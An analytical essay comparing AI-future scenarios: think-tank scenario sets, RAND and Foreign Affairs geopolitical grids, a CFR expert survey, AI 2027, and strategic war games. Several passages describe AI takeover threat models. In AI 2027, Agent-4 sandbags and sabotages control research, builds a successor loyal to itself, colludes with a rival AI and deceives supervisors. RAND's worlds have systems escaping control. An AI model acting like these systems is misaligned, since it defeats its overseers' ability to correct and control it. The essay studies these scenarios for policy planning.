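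Even the best guess about a complicated future is probably wrong. Suppose a scenario has a 60 percent chance of being right about capability, and the same chance for each further axis if it was right about the ones before. Its chance of being right about all six is under 5 percent, though it might still be the most likely of the five scenarios.

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which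 made the suspension easier to believe. Scenario writers include such reasons deliberately, because a department can plan for a world only if it understands how that world works. A reader who finds the Take-Off scenario convincing has learned how it could happen, but very little about how likely it is.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

*The future of AI*, a study by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has two main axes. The first is whether AI research automates itself and capability grows rapidly, or progress is gradual. The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. The study has five scenarios, each with two endings.

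The two axes simplify a longer procedure. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. For example, a safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. The cutoff is arbitrary, but observers could check whether it had been met more easily than they could decide whether global cooperation deserves a 3 or a 4. The team then examined pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Like the British team, it decided not to assign likelihoods.

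The endings show how one event can lead to two different futures. In the Plateau scenario, progress slows until a leading company bets on an enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. In the second, the run succeeds and a rival releases an open model of similar power. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. An official comparing the endings can see that policy on open models may matter most after a breakthrough, which is harder to see in a description of a single year.

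The other four scenarios also split:

- **Big AI:** a few companies come to dominate. Either digital workers drive growth and leave human labour behind, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious AI incident slows development. It then continues cautiously under control, or an unstable pause gives way to renewed competition.
- **Arms Race:** rivalry between the United States and China leads to war over Taiwan or to a long standoff. The team added the standoff after experts suggested that states might avoid direct conflict.
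- **Take-off:** AI systems try to consolidate power for themselves, or advanced development spreads among more developers around the world.

### What the builders never consider

The builders' early choices largely determine what a set of scenarios leaves out. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses from its main factors because it thought they depended largely on AI's level of autonomy, but the British office gave job losses their own axis. The British choice seems better, because employers with the same technology might use it to produce more or to cut staff, depending on wages, laws and what customers want.

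The centre also ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority otherwise. But states have raced to build weapons that could not design better versions of themselves, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. In the British Open Frontier scenario, the United States and China lead hostile blocs even though AI progress is slow.

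Another rule discarded worlds that had both a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone else, and a narrow American lead over China, unless there was also an international agreement. The centre defined the lead as narrow if the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner could not meet both conditions, but a Chinese one would, because the best American developer would be behind. Applied literally, the rule therefore removes worlds in which a Chinese company pulls decisively ahead without an international agreement. The centre may not have intended this, and an American or European defence ministry would surely want to consider such worlds.

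The centre left out the scenario in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely", but because it found misuse more relevant to policy. This choice is reasonable for preparing for danger but a poor basis for deciding whether to allow open models, since an official who compared only the remaining scenarios would see mostly the drawbacks.

The choice of experts also affects the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry ties from its group of 20 to avoid commercial influence, while the British office included reviewers from Google DeepMind and IBM. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems but also have reasons to exaggerate what those systems will do. The centre's group included several specialists in forecasting rapid AI progress, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, and fewer specialists in labour markets.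 A different group might have asked to keep job losses on the list.

The similarities between these two sets of scenarios are weaker evidence for either set than they would be if the teams had worked independently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and Hamish Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advised on both sets. The centre also cited the earlier British exercise as support for its choice of method.

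### Snapshots and end states

The British scenarios describe 2030, and the Centre for Future Generations' endings mostly fall around the end of this decade. The arrangements they describe may not last. The Government Office for Science gives each of its scenarios an outlook to 2040, and most of these outlooks explain how the arrangement could break down. For example, a new design could end the slowdown in Slow Burn, and in Transformation Economy, full automation of AI research could suddenly produce far more capable systems.

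Some changes in these scenarios would be hard to reverse. The office expects that people in Transformation Economy would lose influence as they handed more decisions to AI, even if the systems stayed secure. That is close to the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it could become permanent, but the scores for 2030 would not show whether it had. Even if the world matched Augmented Growth on all six axes in 2030, the scores would not show whether that scenario's workers would still have jobs in 2040. They keep their jobs partly because computing power is scarce and laws require human involvement, but companies could build more data centres and legislators could repeal the laws.

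## The world orders that strategists describe

The British and Brussels scenarios cover jobs, safety and crime as well as international politics. Some American strategists have asked more narrowly which states, companies or machines would hold power once AI could do most of what people do. Two groups of them have each described eight possible worlds, but the two sets have little in common.

### RAND's eight worlds

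In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight long-run geopolitical outcomes. They assume that AGI, which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is possible and would be transformative. They chose the outcomes for the size of their effects and accept that some are unlikely.

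The team reviewed academic work and statements by companies, journalists and technologists, drafted some scenarios, and then interviewed 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The interviewees discussed an earlier set of worlds, based on whether humanity succeeded or failed in governing AGI, which included a "New Renaissance" of scientific discovery under human control. The team revised the set after the interviews, so the experts influenced the final eight worlds but never saw or endorsed them. Only one title, the Corked Bottle, survived the revision. In the early version of that world, people stopped developing AGI, while in the final version the leading powers cheat. The emphasis of the set also changed from how humanity would fare to how the United States would.

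One axis of the final set is whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads. Interviewees often called this important, and governments can influence it, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. The other axis is the outcome. AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or somebody may halt its development.

| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
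|---|---|---|
| United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** developers in America, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips | **The New '90s:** AI favours attackers, so the American government takes control of its development. Rivals trail by more than a year |
| Adversaries gain | **Cold War 2:** America and China build roughly equal AGI and trust each other too little to cooperate on safety | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI suits centralised rule. China's influence spreads while unemployment and disinformation preoccupy America |
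| Both lose | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI becomes cheap, and companies, criminals and many states use it faster than governments can respond | **The AGI Coup:** a few companies deploy AGI in haste. The systems work together, escape control and become too essential to switch off |
| Development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** after a serious accident, America and China sign a treaty restricting AGI, and both evade it | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind permanently and may resort to force, perhaps over Taiwan |

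Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions behind each world so that officials can watch for signs that an assumption is failing. The coalition of democracies, for instance, depends on allies much more than the New '90s does. It needs them to agree to restrict chips, because the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a serious quarrel between the United States and the Netherlands would make that world less likely.

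The outcome labels reflect an American point of view. Cold War 2 counts as a gain for America's adversaries even though the two sides end up about equal, because Pavel and colleagues measure each country's power against its position before AGI, when the United States was ahead. They also considered an outcome in which both superpowers gain on the rest of the world, but included it in the first two because one superpower usually gains more than the other. For people in other countries, the gap between the superpowers and everybody else may matter more than which superpower is slightly ahead.

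The two scenarios in which AI development halts are the least convincing as end states. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as having no effect on geopolitics, but one of these scenarios leads to a treaty that both main signatories are breaking, and the other leads to a threat of war. The second, Mushroom Cloud Computing, ends while China is still deciding whether to use force, so it leaves open who would win a war, whether AI research would end, and what would prevent the survivors from restarting it.

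The report also says little about how long any of these worlds would last. In the New '90s, the United States might use its lead to stop anyone from ever catching up, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But its lead might also fade, as the American dominance that gives the scenario its name did within a generation.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs, start from what a government might know before the outcome is settled. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the American government. They ask three questions and allow two answers to each:

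- **Does superintelligence arrive?** If not, AI stays "bounded and jagged". It may be superb at mathematics or coding but weak at judgement, and progress stops for an extended period.
- **Can rivals catch up easily?** They might steal a model, or train a cheaper one to imitate it, which engineers call distillation. Catching up is hard if the best AI depends on chips, data centres and expertise that rivals cannot quickly acquire.
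- **Is China racing to build the most advanced AI?** It might instead concentrate on using existing systems and copying American breakthroughs when they appear.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What the United States faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race, whose winner might keep its lead |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Sole leadership, and the job of persuading other countries to trust it |
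| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread of superintelligence, so that defending against misuse comes first |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others could end once they began to race |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead, with time to work on safety and share the gains |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread its systems around the world before China does |
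| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | A technology like many before it, in which open-source models probably dominate |

The grid is most useful for showing that the same policy can help in one world and do harm in another. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls on chips as far as anyone could enforce them. In World Three, the controls would be nearly useless if China had developed good chips of its own, but could still delay it if it was catching up through theft or distillation. In World Seven, they might backfire, because the contest would be over whose systems other countries adopted. Two officials may therefore disagree about export controls only because they disagree about how easy it is to copy a model.

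Some of these worlds look unstable. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost overnight, which would turn World Two into World One. American policy can also change which world emerges, since export controls are meant to make catching up harder.

The three questions leave out whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several of the worlds and suggest adding a choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence if the technology comes within reach. They should probably add that choice now, because half of their worlds already contain superintelligence, and winning the race in World One would be worth very little if the winner could not control what it had built.

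### One case in both schemes

Pavel and colleagues sort worlds mainly by how things turn out, while Sullivan and Feldman sort them by the conditions in which governments have to act. Sullivan and Feldman's World One could therefore lead to at least four of RAND's worlds: the New '90s if the United States won the race, Cold War 2 if both countries finished together, the AGI Coup if neither could control its systems, or Mushroom Cloud Computing if China expected to lose. The New '90s could also grow out of World Two.

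RAND also assumes that AGI will be transformative unless people stop it. Sullivan and Feldman allow for the technology falling short on its own, as in their World Eight, where AI is useful but unremarkable. RAND has no equivalent world. This is not a mistake, since Pavel and colleagues say that their set is not exhaustive, but a ministry that relied on that set alone would have no plan for a decade in which AI disappoints.

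Suppose an American company builds a system in January that matches skilled people at every intellectual task, and a Chinese company has an equally good one by May. Catching up was easy, so in Sullivan and Feldman's scheme this must be World Three, Four, Seven or Eight. To choose among them, an official would need to know whether progress will continue to superintelligence and whether China is racing or only copying. It is World Three if progress continues and China is racing, and World Eight if progress stalls and China is only copying. The system is hard to place because it falls short of superintelligence but isn't jagged either.

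The same case does not fit RAND's New '90s, where rivals are more than a year behind. The outcome then depends on who else can copy the system and what they can do with it. The likely result is the Wild Frontier if almost anyone can build one cheaply, and Cold War 2 if only the two superpowers can afford to. If China has the model but too few chips to run it widely, while America and its allies use it throughout their economies, the coalition of democracies may still come out ahead. Pavel and colleagues say they do not know whether following quickly would be enough to capture the benefits of AGI.

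Europe shows that a region can be much closer to the leaders in AI models than in the computing infrastructure needed to use them. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds that European AI companies lag 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, but Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. On models alone, Europe might count as finding it fairly easy to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that software may be much easier to copy than hardware, but their second question, which asks how easy it is to catch up, allows only one answer for both.

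Four months may also be a longer lead than it sounds. If AI had made the American company's research ten times as fast, the company could make more progress in four months than it used to make in three years. RAND measures its one-year threshold in calendar time, so a lead that looks too short for the New '90s could still be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

### What foreign policy experts expect

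Neither set of worlds comes with probabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed expectations from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report the results from 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents used sliders to estimate how many actors would be able to build frontier AI (the most advanced AI of the time) in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. They also estimated how far the major countries would follow common, enforceable rules for AI by then. The questionnaire names the four combinations Regulated Bipolarity (few actors, common rules), Contested Hegemony (few actors, competing rules), Inclusive Governance (many actors, common rules) and Fragmented Multipolarity (many actors, competing rules).

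More than 80 percent of respondents expected low coherence in governance. They split on capability, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent expecting diffusion. Only 10 percent placed their answer between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, so an average would describe a world that hardly any of them expected. The published percentages imply that at least a third of respondents expected Fragmented Multipolarity and at least a quarter expected Contested Hegemony, while fewer than a fifth expected either of the worlds with common rules.

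In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the split probably reflects two incompatible views of the technology. One group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford. The other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. This disagreement is close to Sullivan and Feldman's question about catching up. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in a paper for OpenAI based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, conclude that technical uncertainty allows incompatible visions of international security.

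The questionnaire's wording may also have contributed to the split. It explained that the frontier moves, so a country that in 2035 can build a far better model than today's best might still be well behind. Respondents who forgot this would have leaned towards diffusion. The labels also defined only the two ends of the scale. Brandt and Segal describe the 46 percent as expecting two or three capable actors, but a respondent who expected seven might have set the slider a third of the way along and been counted in the same group.

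The share of respondents who expected concentration fell with age, from 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 to 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group made up 41 percent of those who gave their age. In the two younger groups combined, about 57 percent expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion depends on who happened to reply. The older experts may still be right, since they have watched other expensive technologies become cheap.

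CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes, and it does not claim that they represent any wider population. Of the respondents, 73 percent rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39 percent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly. Of those who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America, 5 percent in Europe and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1 percent, or at most two or three people per region.

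The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, which surveyed strategists and forecasters about the next ten years in general, had a more varied sample than CFR's, with 447 respondents from 72 countries, although about half were American. The narrowness of CFR's sample matters most for its questions about poorer countries. For example, 64 percent of its respondents, almost none of whom live in the Global South, said that the region would benefit meaningfully only if developers found ways to build AI with far less data, energy and computing power.

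The survey may be more useful as a guide to which events to watch, because people who disagreed about 2035 could often agree about what would change their minds. More than 65 percent of respondents said an open-source model as good as the best private ones would spread frontier capability, and more than 60 percent said nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate it. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent.

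### Who is missing

None of RAND's eight worlds has a company that keeps control of AGI and uses it to dominate governments, although companies cause trouble in the Wild Frontier and build the systems that take over in the AGI Coup. The omission is surprising because American AI development is mostly private. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He warns that a company could cut a weaker state off from its models during a dispute over tax or content rules. In the CFR survey, 75 percent of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states. The Centre for Future Generations did include a world in which a company uses AGI to dominate governments, as one ending of its Big AI scenario.

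Other countries mostly appear in the American schemes as allies, customers or bystanders. Sullivan and Feldman make China's strategy one of their three questions and say that the grid would need to change if another competitor emerged. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a later study from another Washington think tank, is also about the United States and China. This focus is understandable, since Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15 percent. He also describes a group of middle powers, including the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, that hope to become strong in one part of the supply chain, such as chips or energy, or to gain more from using AI than from inventing it. He doubts that they could catch up if AI began to improve itself.

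European writers give Europe a larger role. Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They argue that, on present trends, Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic marginalisation. These two outcomes are barely distinct in RAND's American worlds. In the New '90s, for example, Washington decides who gets access to the most advanced AGI, and a European government might accept whatever terms it offered or refuse and grow poorer.

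Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order a report on how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help to keep the peace, but they do not describe a world they would prefer. The Centre for Future Generations is more concrete. In one ending of its Plateau scenario, automated hacking is widespread and the European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. European and American accounts are not entirely separate, since RAND contributed to both, and Negele and colleagues restricted their core review to publications in English.

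In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, co-hosted a day of discussion with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The resulting CIGI report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls its findings preliminary and urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

Chinese officials have described the order they want mainly in terms of governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Sullivan and Feldman see Chinese governance proposals as a way for Beijing to export its own standards. Both could be true, because a rule that shares AI more widely may also favour the country that wrote it. The African Union's AI strategy, which its member governments endorsed in 2024,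 is about development in fields such as farming, health and education. Li's proposal and the African Union's strategy both emphasise access to AI more than the American schemes do, though neither is a theory of the world after AGI.

Governments in different positions can rank the same worlds in opposite orders. World Two, in which the United States alone has superintelligence, would be one of the easier worlds for Washington to manage. For Indonesia, it would mean a single supplier of the best AI and no rival supplier to use as leverage. World One would be more dangerous for everybody, but Indonesia could bargain with both sides while the race lasted. If Indonesian planners drew up their own eight worlds, they might well replace the question of whether China is racing with the question of whether a country that dislikes its supplier's terms can find another supplier.

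## Single detailed scenarios and strategic games

A writer who follows one future month by month has to decide who acts next, what those people know and what has already happened, whereas officials can give global cooperation a score of 2 out of 5 without explaining who refused to cooperate or why.

The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025). Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it livelier. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal OpenBrain's best model, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. They can take a useful model now, or wait for a much better one and risk no longer being able to break in. A security score would not reveal this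 dilemma, because it depends on the order of events. An American official reading the scenario can ask how good the company's defences need to be, and by which month.

### From faster research to a committee vote

OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research. By early 2026, the company makes progress on algorithms 50 percent faster with its model Agent-1 than it would without it. China pools its companies' researchers and computers, but has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace. The company does not release it, and the only outsiders who know what it can do are a few dozen American officials and China's spies. Advisers persuade the president not to nationalise the company. He demands better security instead, but China steals the model in February before the changes can help.

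Agent-3 soon writes code better than any human, and by September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on controlling AI. It does better at that work when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been doing it badly on purpose. The findings leak to the press. In October a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that China is about two months behind.

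The story branches at this vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on with quick fixes. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals. The successor wins the trust of the officials supervising it and makes a deal with China's AI, which is equally disloyal. Both governments mistake the deal for a peace treaty. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

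In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. The company shuts down Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. The American government merges the leading AI projects, and the merged project produces a superintelligence that obeys the committee. People grow rich and start to settle the solar system. But a handful of people now control the most powerful technology in history, and the outcome is good only if they behave well.

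### What the writers argue for and what they only narrate

Kokotajlo and colleagues published separate research on when AI might automate its own development, how fast it would then improve and what goals it might acquire. Their forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They call this part substantially more grounded than the rest, because AI itself starts to change those trends from 2027.

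Their best guess is that AI takes one year, 2027, to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. They think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. At the slow end, the committee would vote around the end of 2030, after another presidential election and perhaps with a treaty already in force. The committee might then vote differently, or might not exist.

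They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well. The race ending has better support. Research on goals gives reasons why training might produce a system with goals its developers did not intend, and why the system might hide them. If it also became far more capable than its supervisors, they could well lose control of it. But the false treaty, the date and the biological weapons are storytelling, and a reader could reject all three and still fear the same result.

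The slowdown ending needs more luck. Researchers learn within months how to make superintelligence obey people, nobody on the committee uses it to stage the kind of snap coup that Amadori and colleagues describe, and a bloodless coup brings democracy to China. The first at least has a mechanism, since supervisors can catch a model plotting if they can read its reasoning. The scenario gives little reason to expect the committee to restrain itself, though that restraint matters most to whether anyone would want to live in the resulting world.

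### What the early predictions can confirm

The team later graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the story, and later revised that figure upward. This is a respectable result for forecasts of a fast-moving technology. If progress stayed at 65 percent of the story's pace, the vote of October 2027 would come in early 2029, though a steady rate is a doubtful assumption in a story about acceleration.

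The grade is much weaker evidence about the endings. Both share the same history up to October 2027, so even a perfect record until then would not favour one over the other. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power from past trends, but they have no such trend for predicting a committee's vote or an AI's hidden goals. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions he published in 2021. He had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond, but says he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, so his record does not cover that period either.

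Early success should still raise a reader's confidence somewhat. Suppose she gives a 30 percent chance that the team understands how AI capability grows. She thinks the team had an 80 percent chance of getting 2025 about this right if it does understand, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. After seeing the results, she should raise the 30 percent to 46 percent. But if she thinks a correct account of capability would have only a 5 percent chance of leading to the race ending, her estimate for that whole story rises from 1.5 percent to 2.3 percent.

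### Ten steps at 80 percent

If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

The steps in a real story are rarely independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95 percent chance if it is fast and a 65 percent chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80 percent chance on average, but the chance that all ten happen is now 31 percent, because if the first few steps happen, progress is probably fast. The table shows how much the chance of all ten can vary when each step, taken alone, has an 80 percent chance.

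| How the steps are related | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11% |
| All depend on whether progress is fast or slow, as above | 31% |
| Each has a 95% chance once all the earlier ones have happened | 50% |
| All happen or none do | 80% |

Dependence between steps can also make a story less likely. If one step tends to prevent another, the chance of getting all ten can fall to zero. In *AI 2027*, better models make theft more attractive, so one step raises the chance of another. But a theft might also frighten the Americans into security so strict that it slows their research, and the later steps would then be less likely to happen on schedule.

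This arithmetic applies to one exact story, and critics of AI risk sometimes misuse it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people break an outcome into many stages, give each too low a probability and multiply them until the outcome looks impossible. They often forget that the outcome can happen in other ways. If there are twenty routes to losing control of AI, each with a 1 percent chance, and no two can happen together, the total chance is 20 percent.

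### Why detail persuades

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, although adding a detail cannot make it more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Forecasters made this mistake in 1982 when they rated a diplomatic break as more likely if it came with an invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. In one group, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Fewer people make the mistake when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly ask how many of 100 futures in which China steals Agent-2 also have AIs that conspire across borders.

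Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. If this carries over to AI, a story about a sudden takeover may make readers worry too much about that and too little about a gradual loss of influence, which is harder to picture.

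Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining a different outcome as well can reduce the bias. The two endings of *AI 2027* may therefore help a little. But superintelligence arrives before the end of the decade in both, so neither helps a reader picture a world in which it arrives in 2045 or not at all.

Defenders of such stories make a good point when they reply that the stories are meant to expose assumptions. For example, the 50 percent speed-up from Agent-1 covers the whole process of improving algorithms, including the wait for experiments, so a critic who thinks experiments will hold research back can identify the number they think is too high. Kokotajlo and colleagues also accept that research will run into diminishing returns. If ordinary researchers would exhaust the available improvements in ten years, AI that worked a hundred times as fast would exhaust them in about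 37 days, and progress would then stall. A critic can ask how many years of improvement are left at the ordinary pace.

But this defence is only partial, because Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy and put a year in the title. They also hope the story will "rhyme with reality", which is a more modest claim and a fairer one for its last chapters.

### Hopeful stories

Detailed accounts of a good outcome are rarer. *AI Pathways*, published by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes two hopeful scenarios for 2035. In one, people build powerful tools but hold back from building autonomous general systems. In the other, many separate groups develop AI and prioritise technologies that protect people, a strategy known as defensive acceleration.

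Each added detail makes a hopeful scenario less likely, just as it does a frightening one, so neither of these worlds is likely to arrive exactly as described. The scenarios are useful if they explain what keeps the arrangement going when somebody wants to leave it. In the world of tools, for instance, a company that secretly built an autonomous general system might take all its competitors' customers, so somebody would need to be able to detect this and stop it.

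In a footnote, CIGI considers a similar world, in which a coordinated global ban keeps AI below human level. It thinks such a world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than one in which only technical obstacles held AI back, since a single discovery could remove those obstacles. It also expects the ban to be hard to maintain. A government that wanted to avoid superintelligence would need a month-by-month account of such a world rather than a footnote.

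### Letting other people choose the moves

When a single team writes a scenario, it chooses every move. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early enthusiast for political war games, pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, other players do some of those things. This is one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues used war games in preparing *AI 2027*.

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers mainly at Oxford and Cambridge, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort, publicly or in secret, before it knows what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

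*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. The hosts included universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 of the games included people working, or training to work, on AI or its governance.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Yet many players already knew about the dangers and warned the other teams. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party then cheated. Games tended to go better if the teams paused earlier, before anyone came close to AGI.

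Players may gamble in the last turn partly because, unlike a real president, they won't have to live with the consequences. The rules also produced some of the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies usually outpaced governments, but they had designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. The finding therefore shows that players seldom acted early enough, but it isn't evidence of how far ahead real companies would be.

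Players representing the Chinese government usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government. Partly as a result, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This is weak evidence about China, since 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain and none of the listed locations was in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also doubt that players who feel confident in a role are playing it accurately.

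Another limitation, which the three facilitators disclose, is that they also designed the game and wrote the paper, and that they filled in the form recording what happened for only 17 of the games.

### A crisis meeting and a day of discussion

In RAND's two-hour Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people play members of the American president's most senior national security committee, facing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They recommend a response, hear how the crisis has developed, and then recommend another. Rich Girven, writing for the team, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

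*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these meetings. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the others were analysts. In the scenario, they learned that a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. If China had done it, they thought America should treat it as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They could not easily do both. In the second hour they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and many thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

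A government can act on this finding without knowing how likely the attack is. It could invest in ways to trace an AI system to its owner and prepare defensive measures that would work no matter who the attacker is. Participants suggested better protection for military communications and plans to disable dangerous robots.

In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found over six runs that participants' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage and how much time they thought remained to act. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the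 government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

RAND has since used the format for a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of this exercise with 119 participants. The main weakness of these exercises is that nobody plays the other side. In the cyberattack scenario, participants receive the same news in the second hour whatever they recommended in the first, so they never find out whether China would have accepted their offer of cooperation.

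The CIGI workshop in Ottawa was a structured discussion rather than a game. Its roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The organisers combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 possible worlds, and chose five they thought challenging or neglected. In two of these, people could control superintelligence. The organisers considered such control highly unlikely in the near future, but included it because companies and governments are counting on it.

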